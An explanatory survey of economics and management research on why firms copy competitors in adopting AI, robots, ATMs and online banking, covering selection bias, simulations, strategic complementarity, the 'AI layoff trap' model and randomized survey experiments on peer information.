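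### Why success stories mislead

Copying what has worked seems the most sensible of the three, but it depends on seeing the failures too. Suppose a claims system works at only one insurer in five, and the trade press reports every success but only one failure in ten. For every 100 adopters, readers see 20 successes and 8 failures, a success rate of 71%. This is above the 66% at which the $10 million system in the earlier example seemed worth buying. An insurer that took the published cases at face value would expect to gain about $0.8 million, but on average it would lose about $7 million.

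An insurer that knew how rarely the press reports failures could correct for it. *Moonshots, Investment Booms, and Selection Bias in the Transmission of Cultural Traits* (Hirshleifer and Plotkin) models firms that adopt a risky project one after another, and assumes that they don't make this correction, a mistake called selection neglect. Large successes are also more visible than small ones. If 999 of 1,000 start-ups fail and one becomes as large as Google, people talk mainly about that one. Hirshleifer and Plotkin propose this as an explanation for investment booms and waves of innovation.

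In one experiment, people made the mistake even though the bias was easy to see. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* reports that participants saw examples of successful founders, either college dropouts or graduates, and then bet on a company. Those who had seen the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a company founded by a dropout than those who had seen the graduates. Most were at least moderately confident, and many wrote explanations of why dropping out would help. The examples were true, so checking the facts would not have protected the participants.

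Hindsight also makes it harder to learn from other firms. The organizational researcher Jerker Denrell told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that people tend to call essentially the same behavior visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly. A chief executive who cut half the staff before a good year could become a model for others, whether or not the cuts contributed to the good results.

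*In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) presents a model in which firms that think they are failing copy their most successful peers. Waves of adoption arise even when the innovation is worthless. Some adopters do well by luck and others copy them. As the number of adopters grows, so does the number of lucky ones to copy. When the luck runs out, firms abandon the practice and look for another. This could explain why firms keep taking up and dropping management techniques, without assuming an irrational wish to conform. The model assumes only that firms fail to distinguish luck from the effect of the practice.

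### Simulating the difference

*When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) uses a simulation to compare copying the crowd with copying the successful. Each of 1,000 firms watches about four others for up to 100 periods. A firm's value grows by an average of 150% per period if it has adopted digital technology and by 15% if it has not. Under one rule, a firm adopts once the share of adopters among the firms it watches reaches a threshold, on average 70%. Under the other, it counts only the watched firms that are worth more than itself. The paper defines a "cascade" as a rapid rise in adoption to at least half of all firms. This differs from an information cascade because the simulated firms follow a rule and do not weigh evidence.

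Such a rise occurred in 99% of runs when firms copied successful firms, and in the median run 90% of firms adopted. It never occurred when firms copied the crowd, and median adoption stayed at 1.2%. Almirall and colleagues conclude that in their model the technology spreads because visibly successful firms have adopted it, not because it has become common.

Much of this difference comes from simple arithmetic. Only 1% of firms start as adopters, so a firm that needs 70% of its four neighbors to have adopted will almost never see enough adopters. A firm with only one neighbor worth more than itself needs only that neighbor to adopt. When firms had to see at least two successful adopters among those they watched, the rapid rise disappeared. It returned when firms watched 20 or 50 others and enough well-placed firms had adopted at the start.

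The size of the technology's advantage also matters. In runs where adopters' returns varied less, adoption took off in 85% of cases if the technology multiplied growth by ten, in 60% if it multiplied growth by three, and never if the multiple was 1.5. Few firms have seen gains from AI on anything like this scale. The authors set the other conditions close to the point at which adoption takes off, so that differences between rules would show, and did not fit the model to data on real firms. Because the simulated technology is far superior, successful firms are usually worth copying, so the results do not show whether the same rule would spread a useless technology, as it did in Strang and Macy's model.

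Other simulations reach different conclusions because they start from different assumptions. Posen, Yi and Lee (2020), in *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies*, compared firms that adopt practices common among leading firms with firms that copy the single best performer they can see. Copying the best performer worked better when the same practices suited every firm, but adopting common practices worked better when firms in different markets needed different ones. This was because firms that adopted common practices were less likely to import one that suited only another market. *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026) found that drawing on a whole community's knowledge did no better than copying one firm if the imitator could not judge whether a practice suited its own organization.

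Simulations can show that a rule is enough to produce a pattern, and which assumptions the pattern depends on, but not which rule real firms follow. To identify the rule firms follow in adopting AI, a researcher would need to know which competitors each firm watched, when those competitors adopted AI and how they were performing at the time. Adoption by a thriving competitor should influence a firm more than adoption by a struggling one if firms copy the successful, but equally if they copy the crowd.

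## Competition as a reason to move with rivals

A competitor's adoption can matter even to a firm that has nothing to learn from it. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example still gives a $10 million claims system a 70% chance of working after a rival buys one. The rival may use its lower costs to cut premiums and win customers, or it may hire the few local engineers who can install such systems. In either case, the insurer loses more by waiting than it would have if the rival had not bought the system.

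On the earlier figures, waiting a year was worth about $2.7 million more than buying at once. The insurer should buy now if the delay would cost it more than that, counting only losses that an early purchase would prevent. If the system fails, it gives the rival no cost advantage, so the insurer risks losing customers only in the 70% of cases where the system works. For buying now to be better, the loss in those cases has to exceed about $3.8 million, which is a little over 25,000 customers at $150 of future profit each.

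Losing customers to a rival can make adoption less attractive if the insurer would lose them whether or not it adopts. Suppose the rival takes a quarter of the insurer's customers either way. The insurer then needs only 750 claims handlers, and a working system saves it $3 million a year instead of $4 million. If the insurer could not wait, the purchase would need an 88% chance of success to be worthwhile, up from 66%.

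Adoption decisions are strategic complements when a firm's gain from adopting rises as its competitors adopt, and strategic substitutes when the gain falls. It is often unclear in advance which applies. *Strategic Online-Banking Adoption* (Hernández-Murillo, Llobet and Fuentes, 2006) points out that adoption by competitors can reduce both the profit a bank makes with the technology and the profit it makes without it. Whether the bank's incentive to adopt strengthens or weakens depends on which profit falls further.

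### When a rival's adoption lowers the gain

Karshenas and Stoneman's *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects* describes two ways earlier adopters can reduce the gain for later ones. In a stock effect, each adopter produces more cheaply, so the industry's output grows, the price of its product falls, and the next adopter earns less from the same machine. In an order effect, the first adopters take scarce resources, such as the best sites or the available skilled workers, that later ones then cannot have.

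Order effects can still make firms adopt at about the same time. If the second insurer to install a system will find no engineers to hire, each insurer has a reason to move before the other. Both may rush to install it, even though neither would gain from doing so after the other had hired the engineers. An observer could easily mistake this for copying.

Karshenas and Stoneman looked for both effects in the spread of computer-controlled machine tools among British engineering firms and found little evidence of either. Adoption depended strongly on differences between firms, and its spread was consistent with firms learning from existing users. A single type of machine tool probably changes a firm's total costs too little to move the industry's price. That may not hold for a system that replaces most of an insurer's claims staff.

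### How a small push becomes a large one

Where adoption decisions are strategic complements, a subsidy or a price cut by a vendor affects each firm twice, once directly and once through its competitors. Suppose that the direct effect raises every firm's probability of adopting by x percentage points. If firms also respond to one another with a reaction slope of β, as in the trucking and warehousing example, and correctly expect what the others will do, the total rise in adoption, a, satisfies a = x + βa. Therefore

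a = x / (1 − β).

With a reaction slope of 0.5, a push of 5 points produces a total rise of 10. Firms first respond to the push with 5 points, then to each other's responses with 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, reaching 8.75 points after three rounds. The formula gives the final total but not the length of a round, which could be a month for a chatbot subscription and several years for a factory. If adoption decisions are strategic substitutes, β is negative and the total rise is smaller than the push. With β = −0.5, a push of 5 points produces a rise of about 3.3.

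Some of the extra adoption can come from firms that received no subsidy. If a subsidy directly raises adoption by 5 points at half of the firms, the average direct effect is 2.5 points, and adoption rises by 5 points on average. The increase is 7.5 points among subsidized firms and 2.5 points among the others.

The formula becomes unreliable as the slope, β, approaches 1. A push of 5 points eventually raises adoption by 25 points if the slope is 0.8 and by 50 if it is 0.9, so a small error in measuring the slope produces a large error in the forecast. At a slope of 1 or more, the formula gives no meaningful answer, and adoption would keep rising until every firm had adopted or the slope fell.

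It also assumes that the slope is the same at every level of adoption. Suppose that 20% of the firms in an industry will adopt regardless of what the others do, 20% never will, and the remaining 60% will adopt only if they expect at least half of the industry to do so. Adoption can settle at 20%, if the 60% expect too few adopters, or at 80%, if they expect enough. A push from 20% to 25% sets off no further adoption. A temporary subsidy that brought adoption to 50% would raise it to 80%, where it would stay after the subsidy ended. A researcher who measured the reaction slope at 20% would get zero and conclude that competitors did not matter.

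Shared networks of bank teller machines have this structure, because each bank that joins lets the other members' customers use its machines and so makes membership more valuable. McAndrews and Kauffman (1993), in *Network Externalities and Shared Electronic Banking Network Adoption*, explain that such a network can end up small or large depending on what banks expect of one another. They also cite a theoretical result by Cabral that if banks see others' decisions with a slight delay, only the path with the fewest members at each date remains possible. They studied Yankee 24, a network that opened to banks in five New England states in 1987. By 1991 about 47% of the banks in their sample had joined, and banks joined sooner when the network was already large and when their markets had many branches where machines could go. These banks gained directly from one another's membership, so the case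 shows complementarity without any threat from a rival.

### Bank teller machines

Before shared networks spread, banks installed cash machines for their own customers, and a machine at one bank could draw customers away from another. Timothy Hannan and John McDowell studied the adoption histories of American banks from 1971 to 1979 with a failure-time method, which medical researchers also use to study survival. For each year, the method estimates the probability that each bank that has not yet adopted will do so, given its circumstances. It can therefore include banks that had still not adopted when the data ended.

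Hannan and McDowell (1984), in *The Determinants of Technology Adoption*, found that larger banks were more likely to adopt ATMs, as were banks in local markets where a few banks held most of the deposits. In *Rival Precedence* (1987), they also measured whether any other bank in the same local market had already installed ATMs and what share of the banks there had done so. Both raised the probability that a bank without ATMs would adopt them, with bank size, local wages, market growth and concentration held constant. The response to rivals was weaker in concentrated markets, and large banks tended to be the first in their market to adopt.

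*Behind the Diffusion Curve*, another analysis of teller machines, also found that a bank was more likely to adopt them where more of its competitors already had. It found that market concentration sped up adoption only while few banks in the market had machines.

These results are consistent with a competitive threat but don't establish one, because a bank could also have learned from a neighbor's machine that customers would use it. Hannan and McDowell's *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure* (1990) gives the competitive explanation some support. It concluded that banks had had some success in using the machines to attract customers from competitors. Local markets became more concentrated when large banks adopted the machines and less concentrated when small banks did. A bank without machines therefore risked losing customers to rivals.

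A shared cause is harder to exclude. If a city's residents were unusually willing to use machines, its banks would have adopted them one after another without reacting to each other, and the wage and growth figures might not reveal this. Saloner and Shepard (1995), in *Adoption of Technologies with Network Effects*, found that banks with more branches adopted teller machines sooner, because customers gain more from a bank's machines when they can use them in more places. Several such banks in one city would probably have adopted early even if each had ignored the rest. Karshenas and Stoneman also objected that Hannan and McDowell had asked only whether adoption was profitable, not whether waiting would be more profitable. A bank that expects machines to get cheaper may wait, and may then buy at the same time as others for that reason.

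One way to deal with shared causes is to find a competitor that adopted for reasons unrelated to the local market. Gowrisankaran and Stavins (2002), in a working paper on a system for electronic payments between banks, proposed looking at small branches of large banks. A large bank chooses its payment system for the whole company, so its decision depends little on conditions in a town where it has one small branch. If the town's other banks then adopt more often, the large bank's choice is a more likely cause than local conditions.

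Hernández-Murillo and his co-authors had better data on who competed with whom. They followed 4,103 American banks from early 2003, when none of them let customers make transactions online, to the end of 2006, when 1,599 still did not. For each bank and quarter, they calculated the share of local deposits held by competitors that already offered the service, giving more weight to the markets where the bank did most of its business. When that share was ten percentage points higher, the bank's probability of adopting in a given quarter was 0.34 to 0.40 percentage points higher, from a base of about 5%. Over a year, the chance of adopting would be about 20% instead of 18.5%.

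The effect remained when Hernández-Murillo and colleagues allowed for the possibility that local conditions were driving both the bank and its competitors. It was modest, though, and they judged that a bank's own finances mattered considerably more. One extra percentage point of bad loans lowered a bank's probability of adopting in a given quarter by about half a percentage point, while ten extra points of competitors' adoption raised it by less than that. Learning is a less likely explanation here than for the first teller machines, because about half of American banks already offered online banking when the study began and its value was fairly well known.

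### The AI layoff trap

In the bank studies, a firm that fails to adopt loses customers to a competitor. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a different link between firms. Workers are also customers, so when a firm replaces them with AI, they have less to spend at every firm in the sector.

Their basic model has N identical firms in one sector and a single period. Each firm starts with the same number of jobs and chooses what share of them to automate. Automating a job saves s, the difference between the wage w and the cost of AI. Fitting AI into the firm's work becomes more expensive with each further job, at a rate k. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's products, while owners spend nothing there. Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their lost income through new jobs or transfers. Each automated job therefore removes

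ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

of spending from the sector. Because the firms are identical and sell at the same price, each bears only ℓ/N of that loss. A firm that considers its own profit automates up to the share (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the firms could choose a common share to maximize their joint profit, they would stop at (s − ℓ)/k.

The paper's illustrative values are an AI cost of 30% of the wage, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3. In an example with ten firms and a $50,000 wage, the cost of fitting AI into the work rises steadily from zero for the first job to $50,000 for the last. Automating a job saves $35,000 before that cost and removes $17,500 of spending, $1,750 of it from the firm that automated. Each firm automates 66.5% of its jobs, although all ten would earn the most if each automated 35%. Profit rises by about $580 per original job, compared with about $3,060 if they all stopped at 35%. But if one firm stopped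 at 35% on its own, its profit would fall by about $1,900 per original job, because it would give up some of the savings and still bear its share of the spending removed by the other nine.

How much the firms over-automate depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time and applies the paper's formulas.

| Assumption | Each firm automates | Best for the ten firms jointly |
|---|---|---|
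| Values above | 66.5% | 35% |
| Displaced workers recover 90% of lost income | 69.5% | 65% |
| Displaced workers end up earning 20% more | 71% | 80% |
| Workers spend 5% of income in the sector, not 50% | 69.7% | 66.5% |
| Owners spend half their profits in the sector | 63.6% | 35% |

If new jobs restore all of displaced workers' income, the gap closes, and if those workers end up earning more than before, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider a full recovery unlikely in the near term, because studies of past layoffs found large and lasting losses of earnings. However, those studies followed the people who lost their jobs. Total spending also depends on what everyone else earns, including other people who take the new jobs, so demand may fall only slightly even if displaced workers' losses last.

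A λ of one half is harder to defend for a single industry, because few claims handlers spend half their income on insurance. At 5%, ten insurers acting separately automate almost the same share as they would together, so they have little reason to want an agreement. The "sector" can also be read as the whole economy, where workers do spend most of their income. The lost spending then falls on thousands of unrelated firms, and the gap between acting separately and acting together is again large, but a large number of firms would have to hold back.

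Falling wages reduce automation but do not remove the cause of the gap. If the wage in the example dropped to $40,000, automating a job would save less, so each firm would automate 47% of its jobs, but it would still lose only a tenth of the spending it removed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that lower wages also reduce what the remaining workers can spend.

In the model's basic version, a firm produces the same amount however many jobs it automates, and the price falls until customers buy everything. Customers get as many goods as before, while firms' revenue and workers' total income fall in dollars. In an extension, AI produces more per job than a worker does, so each firm has a further reason to automate, since extra output wins it a larger share of sales. But every firm does the same, so the shares end up where they started and the gap widens. The authors acknowledge that their measure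 of welfare, which counts dollars, understates what consumers gain from lower prices. Total spending in the model also depends only on income, so a lower price never draws in money that people would have spent elsewhere.

In the paper's most extreme result, every firm automates everything and loses by doing so. This result needs two further conditions. Integrating AI into the work must cost nothing extra, and automating a job must save less than the spending it removes. With the values above, the second condition holds only if AI costs more than $32,500 a year for a $50,000 job. Cheaper AI makes each firm more likely to automate, but it also makes the firms more likely to gain as a group.

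Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not measure the effect. They suggest looking for profits that fall while firms lay off large numbers of workers, but say that too few workers have been displaced so far for this pattern to appear. This is consistent with the executives' survey described earlier, in which few saw any effect of AI on employment.

### Why a race is not a herd

In the basic model, no firm reacts to any other, although the paper calls the process an arms race. Competitors' choices lower a firm's profit by the same amount whatever the firm does, so they don't affect its decision, and its reaction slope is zero. Each of the ten firms would automate 66.5% of its jobs even if it expected the other nine to automate none. The firms move together because they face the same wages and technology. If real firms speed up after hearing that a competitor has automated, this model cannot explain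 it.

Strategic complementarity counts as imitation because it makes firms respond to one another, but it differs from herding in that firms don't set aside their own information. For example, an insurer may know exactly how much a claims system saves and buy it only because a rival's lower premiums have made the purchase worthwhile.

A reliable public test can end an information cascade at once, but it would not end the layoff trap, because every firm there already knows the facts, including that all would earn more if all held back. Promising to hold back would not help either, because each firm would gain by breaking its promise. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated job equal to the spending loss that falls on other firms. In the example, the tax would be $15,750, and each firm would then choose to stop at 35%.

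Geography can also help show whether a firm imitates others to compete or to learn. An insurer that sells only in Ohio can learn from one that sells only in Portugal but cannot lose customers to it. If the Ohio insurer follows the Portuguese one as readily as it follows a local rival, it is probably not doing so to protect its market share.

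## Experiments on how firms react to competitors' adoption

Banks adopted ATMs in roughly the pattern expected if they were responding to their rivals, but a shared cause could have produced nearly the same pattern. In three recent experiments, researchers avoided this problem by telling a randomly chosen group of firms how widely their peers already used AI or robots.

### Italian firms, robots and AI

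Cullen and colleagues ran their experiment within the Bank of Italy's yearly survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms answered the questions on technology between February and May 2025. The owner or chief executive typically answered for a smaller firm, and the finance chief for a larger one. Respondents first said whether their firm used robots, generative AI (which produces text or images) or predictive AI (which makes forecasts from data). They then estimated what share of companies of similar size in their sector used any of these.

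Half of the firms next read the figure for their own sector and size class, calculated from the previous year's survey. A metal or engineering firm with 50 or more employees read 59%, and a trading firm with fewer than 50 read 17%. All respondents then said what share of competitors they expected to use the technologies by 2027, and whether their own firm intended to use each one by then.

Among the firms that received no information, 93% underestimated their competitors' adoption by at least 2.5 percentage points, and the average guess was 24.6 points below the survey figure. The information raised the share of competitors that firms expected to adopt from 19.3% to 27.4%, and the share of firms planning to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%, an increase of 6.7 points. If the information had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The increase was 11.2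 points among the firms that had underestimated their competitors most and 3.4 points among the rest. This pattern is consistent with an effect of the information, but chance could explain the difference between the two increases.

Plans to use AI hardly changed. The estimated effects were +2.1 points for predictive AI and −0.2 for generative AI, and neither differs reliably from zero. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect, since increases of up to 7.4 and 5.1 points remain plausible. Cullen and colleagues offer two explanations. About half of the uninformed firms already planned to use AI, which left less room for an increase, and most competitors were only experimenting with it, which gave firms less reason to hurry. The wording of the message may also have mattered, because it combined robots and AI in a single figure. An engineering firm that read 59% may have thought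 mainly of robots.

Among the uninformed firms, those that expected more competitors to adopt were also more likely to plan on using each of the three technologies. Without randomization, a researcher would have wrongly concluded from this correlation that firms follow their competitors into AI as well as into robots. This is an example of Manski's reflection problem, because firms in a sector where AI is useful will both plan to use it and expect others to.

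### How two differences become a slope

The news raised the adoption firms expected from competitors by 8.1 points and their own planned use of robots by 6.7 points. A two-stage estimate essentially divides the second effect by the first, so each extra point of expected adoption produced about 6.7/8.1 = 0.83 points of planned use.

Cullen and colleagues refine this by using the size of each firm's error, since a firm that had guessed 30 points too low received a larger correction than one that was 5 points too low. For each point of error, the correction raised a firm's expectation by 0.34 points and its probability of planning to use robots by 0.24 points. Dividing the second effect by the first gives a reaction slope of about 0.7, and their final estimate is 0.704.

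The division is valid only if the news changed firms' plans solely by changing what they expected their competitors to do by 2027. That is doubtful if firms learn from each other. A manager who reads that 59% of similar firms already use robots or AI may conclude that the machines work, regardless of what the other 41% do later. The slope would then include the effect of this learning and be too high.

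The estimate also gives most weight to firms whose expectations moved most. Exporters, firms with higher sales and firms that already used these technologies had guessed more accurately, so the slope is less informative about them. Even for the other firms the slope is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.31 to 1.10. The feedback formula a = x / (1 − β) would multiply an initial push by 1.4 at the lower end and give no meaningful answer at the upper end. The formula also assumes that firms and their competitors are adopting the same thing, whereas this slope relates a firm's adoption of robots to its competitors' adoption of robots or AI.

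### European firms and their AI budgets

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, ran a similar experiment on AI alone that separated domestic competitors from foreign ones. It was part of the European Central Bank and European Commission's survey on firms' access to finance, which 3,316 firms in twelve euro-area countries answered in the fourth-quarter 2025 round. More than half had fewer than 15 employees. Respondents estimated what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, first in their own country and then in Germany, France and Italy. Interviewers read both actual figures to a randomly chosen half of the respondents.

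Firms again guessed too low, by an average of 14 points for domestic peers and 7 points for foreign ones. In every country, they believed that German, French and Italian firms invested in AI more often than domestic firms did, though in six of the twelve countries, firms invested more often than the average for those three.

The information raised firms' estimates of the share of domestic peers that would invest over the next year from 23.6% to 27.9%, and of the share of foreign peers from 28.2% to 31.5%. Informed firms planned to put 10.13% of their own investment into AI, compared with 8.33% for uninformed firms.

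Each informed firm heard the figures for both domestic and foreign peers, so Baumann and colleagues had to separate the two effects by comparing firms' errors. Some firms had greatly underestimated adoption in their own country but were nearly right about other countries, while others had done the reverse. The news raised a firm's planned AI share by 0.14 points for each point by which it had underestimated its domestic peers, but did not raise it for errors about foreign peers. The two-stage estimate gives a slope of 0.570 for domestic peers and −0.224 for foreign peers, though the foreign slope is not reliably different from zero.

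The foreign result makes the domestic one harder to interpret. Correcting a one-point error about foreign peers also raised the share of domestic peers that a firm expected to invest by 0.15 points. If that expectation drives spending, the planned AI share should have risen by 0.57 × 0.15, or about 0.09 points, but it did not change. In the estimate, a negative effect of foreign investment cancels this rise. Firms may instead respond to a figure about companies like themselves but not to their own inferences about those companies. In that case, 0.57 is not a general measure of how expectations affect spending.

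Informed firms might also have given higher answers without intending to spend more. Respondents who had just heard two percentages may have moved their own answers toward them, or may have wanted to sound up to date. The foreign figure is evidence against both explanations, because it had no detectable effect even though interviewers read it after the domestic one, closer to the question about the firm's own plans.

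### How wrong the firms really were

Whether firms misjudge their peers' adoption depends on which measure of actual adoption is used. Italian firms guessed about 13% on average. Cullen and colleagues note that an official EU survey of firms with at least 10 employees found that 8.2% of Italian firms used AI in 2025, while the Bank of Italy's survey found about 28%. The Bank's figure is higher partly because its survey excludes firms with fewer than 20 employees. The figure shown to Italian firms was broader than either, because it included robots and firms that only planned to adopt by the end of 2024.

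The European experiment has the same difficulty. Firms guessed that about 16% of their domestic peers had invested in AI. That guess is closer to the 13.5% of EU firms that the official survey found using AI than to the 28% that had invested in it by the central bank's count. Investing in AI is different from using it, and the respondents may have been thinking of peers that used it regularly.

Some of the figures also came from very few firms. Interviewers told larger Finnish construction companies that 75% of similar firms had invested, a figure based on eight answers. Small samples spread out the measured errors, but they cannot explain why nearly all of the errors are in the same direction.

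The slopes do not depend on the figures being accurate, since firms only had to believe them, but the policy advice does depend on it. Both research teams suggest that governments could speed up adoption cheaply by publicizing how many firms have adopted. If the published number includes trials and intentions, the campaign would encourage firms to imitate adoption that has not yet happened.

### Two slopes in different units

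The Italian slope of 0.704 measures the change in a firm's chance of adopting robots, while the European slope of 0.570 measures the change in the share of its investment that goes to AI. If 100 firms each expected adoption among their competitors to be ten percentage points higher, about seven more of them would plan to use robots. If a firm that invests €1 million a year expected investment among its domestic peers to be ten points higher, it would move about €57,000 of that to AI. The feedback formula requires the same unit for the firm's response and its competitors' behavior, so the European slope cannot be used in it.

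The table puts the estimates side by side, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Experiment | What the firm plans | Change per extra point of expected adoption by peers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen and colleagues | Use robots by 2027 | 0.70 points | 0.31 to 1.10 |
| Cullen and colleagues | Use predictive AI by 2027 | 0.02 points | −0.46 to 0.50 |
| Cullen and colleagues | Use generative AI by 2027 | 0.07 points | −0.39 to 0.52 |
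| Baumann and colleagues | Invest in AI at all, domestic peers | 0.54 points | −0.22 to 1.31 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Share of investment going to AI, domestic peers | 0.57 points | 0.24 to 0.90 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Share of investment going to AI, foreign peers | −0.22 points | −0.53 to 0.09 |

On this reading, the two experiments do not contradict each other about AI. Neither shows that news about competitors makes more firms take it up. About three quarters of the uninformed European firms already planned to spend something on AI, so most firms could respond only by changing the amount. The Italian experiment asked whether a firm would use AI and counted a plan to experiment the same as a plan to use it extensively, so a firm that already planned to use AI would not have changed its answer if it decided to spend more.

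### Whether plans become adoption

These results all concern intentions, which firms can state in a survey without committing to anything. In the Italian control group, 23% of firms used robots and 38% intended to by 2027, a rise of about 15 points in two years for a technology whose use had been growing only modestly. Many of these plans will probably go unfulfilled. Summaries of the research tend to blur the difference between planning to adopt robots and adopting them. UCLA Anderson Review's *Who Cares When Foreigners Adopt AI?* reported that factories "initiated" robot installations after learning they were behind their competitors, but Cullen and colleagues had measured only what firms intended to do.

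Stated plans can still be informative. TechInformed described a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison of how many businesses expected to use AI with how many used it six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. By the last quarter of 2025 the forecast was close: just over 20% expected to use AI and just over 21% did. These are national totals, though, and they could match even if some firms dropped their plans while others adopted AI without having planned to.

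The best evidence that information leads to adoption comes from *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025), which randomized the information given to firms in a large German survey and then followed them over time. The design, set out in advance in *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), called for about 6,000 firms in three groups. One group received no information, another read about recent studies that had found large productivity gains from generative AI, and the third read how widely firms in its own industry had adopted AI, according to the previous year's survey.

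Both kinds of information raised firms' estimates of how much AI could improve productivity but did not make firms more certain of those estimates, so a firm that was waiting for proof still had a reason to wait. A year later, among firms whose respondent had a lot of authority over decisions, adoption was more likely where the news had raised the estimate. This makes sense, because a respondent without that authority who becomes convinced still has to persuade someone else to approve the purchase.

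Similar evidence may follow for Italy. The registration of the Italian experiment, *An Experiment on AI Adoption* (Cullen et al., 2025), includes a plan for a second survey after twelve months to find out which firms had actually adopted. When the researchers registered the European experiment, *Innovation Across Borders*, they were unsure whether a follow-up would be feasible.

### Learning or competition

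Randomizing the news does not show whether learning or competition drives the response. Cullen et al. and Baumann et al. both tried to separate the two using market concentration, the extent to which a few firms make most of the sales. A monopolist can learn from firms elsewhere but has no competitors to worry about. They reasoned that if competition drives the response, the response should be weaker in concentrated markets.

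The two experiments found opposite patterns by market concentration. In Italy, the slope for robots was 0.734 in the more concentrated sectors and 0.567 in the others, and Cullen and colleagues concluded that learning must play some role. In the European experiment, the slope was 0.418 in the more concentrated markets and 0.803 in the others, which Baumann and colleagues took as a sign of competition. In both experiments, the difference between the two slopes is smaller than its standard error, so chance could easily have produced either pattern.

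The European gap also comes more from dividing by the change in expectations than from differences in firms' behavior. For each point of error about domestic peers, the news raised planned AI spending by 0.144 points in the less concentrated markets and 0.135 in the more concentrated ones. But expectations rose by only 0.17 points in the less concentrated markets, compared with 0.33 in the others. Dividing similar responses by such different changes in expectations produces very different slopes. Baumann and colleagues warn that the estimate for less concentrated markets is unreliable, because the ratio becomes unstable when the news barely changes expectations.

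The reasoning from monopoly is also questionable. A monopolist has no rivals, but a firm with two large rivals may lose more when one of them cuts its costs than a firm with a hundred small rivals would. The response to competitors could therefore be strongest at a middle level of concentration, which splitting firms into high- and low-concentration halves would not show.

The geographic comparison is cleaner. European firms ignored the foreign figure, which suggests that they react to competition more than they learn from other firms. But Baumann and colleagues point out that learning could produce the same result. A Portuguese builder may think that rules, wages and customers in Germany are so different that German builders' investment reveals little about what AI could do in Portugal.

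Menkhoff's experiment comes closest to separating the two motives, because it measured firms' opinion of the technology. Firms that were told only how common AI was in their industry came to think better of its productivity potential, as one would expect if firms learn from each other's adoption. The same information led firms that already used AI to cut their prices, which suggests that they expected tougher competition from rivals with lower costs. Firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their own business, which is hard to explain by fear of losing customers but makes sense if they took their competitors' adoption as a sign of what AI could do for them. Both motives seem to have been present in the same industries, with different effects on users and non-users.

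### Copying competitors' AI hiring

The experiments show that firms respond to their peers, but not whether responding benefits them. Masi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied this question using observational data in *AI skill herding and capital investment*. They used job advertisements and employees' résumés to measure how closely the AI skills a firm sought or employed matched those of its peers, and compared this with how much capital the firm attracted. They call the match "herding", though competitors that need the same skills would advertise for them without copying anyone.

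Matching one's peers brought no reliable gain by itself. The effect depended on a firm's absorptive capacity, its ability to recognize, take in and use outside knowledge. For a firm that attracts $1 million of equity investment a year, the researchers estimate that following its peers brought in about $630,000 more if it had a strong technical workforce and was close to centers of AI research, but about $510,000 less if it was equally close and lacked the technical staff. Firms with earlier AI patents gained between $50,000 and $130,000 from following.

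Investors may have caused part of this pattern. They are drawn to technically strong firms near research centers anyway, and new capital lets these firms advertise for the same fashionable skills as their peers. The researchers' interpretation is also plausible, because a firm without engineers may have nobody who can use what a new AI specialist builds. An experiment that told firms about their peers' hiring and then tracked both hiring and funding could help decide between these explanations.

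It is also unclear what investors were rewarding. Masi and colleagues found the gain when they measured similarity from job advertisements, but not when they measured it from employees' skills, and concluded that investors respond to a firm's stated intentions. *Herding Toward AI* (Godoy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper from the same project, also reports a gain of about $630,000, but measures similarity from employees' profiles. If investors respond to the advertisements, a firm could raise money by advertising AI jobs that it never fills. Neither paper measures profit, so even the larger gain shows only that investors approved of the imitation.

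## Copying to gain legitimacy

If investors reward firms for advertising AI jobs, as Masi and colleagues concluded, a firm can benefit from resembling its peers even if AI does none of its work. Organizational sociologists have argued since the 1970s that organizations adopt many practices to gain legitimacy, which means being seen as modern and properly run.

The best-known account of copying to gain legitimacy is Walter Powell and Paul DiMaggio's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* describes how Powell noticed students arriving for job interviews in bright clothes and changing into business clothes in the bathrooms. He and DiMaggio wondered what makes organizations grow alike too. They argued that organizations in the same field come to resemble each other through rules, imitation and shared professional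 norms, a process they called institutional isomorphism. A field is wider than an industry because it includes suppliers, customers and regulators as well as competitors. Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, distinguish this process from competitive isomorphism, in which a practice spreads because it reduces waste or lowers costs.

### Rules, models and professions

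DiMaggio and Powell described three pressures, which should lead different firms to adopt at different times. Coercive pressure comes from the law and from organizations that a firm depends on. If a state required insurers to accept claims electronically, they would install the software shortly before the deadline, even those that would lose money on it. A large carmaker could put similar pressure on its suppliers by refusing to buy from any that did not take electronic orders. The suppliers that depend most on the carmaker should adopt first, and firms that don't sell to it should not react.

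Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who cannot tell which technology works, or what they want it to achieve, model their firm on others that seem successful. An insurer unsure what to use generative AI for might buy the same chatbot as the largest insurer in the country. This kind of adoption should be most common where results are hardest to measure, and it should follow adoption by prominent firms. Firms can also copy each other unintentionally when employees bring methods from previous jobs.

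Normative pressure comes from professions. Suppose that actuaries learn during their training that a competent insurer sets its prices with machine learning. Insurers that employ many recently trained actuaries will then tend to adopt it, whatever their competitors do. Heugens and Lander point to two ways that professional norms enter companies. Graduates bring the norms with them and apply them as they rise through the ranks, which takes years. Top managers can pick up a new norm much sooner, from peers they meet on boards and in trade associations.

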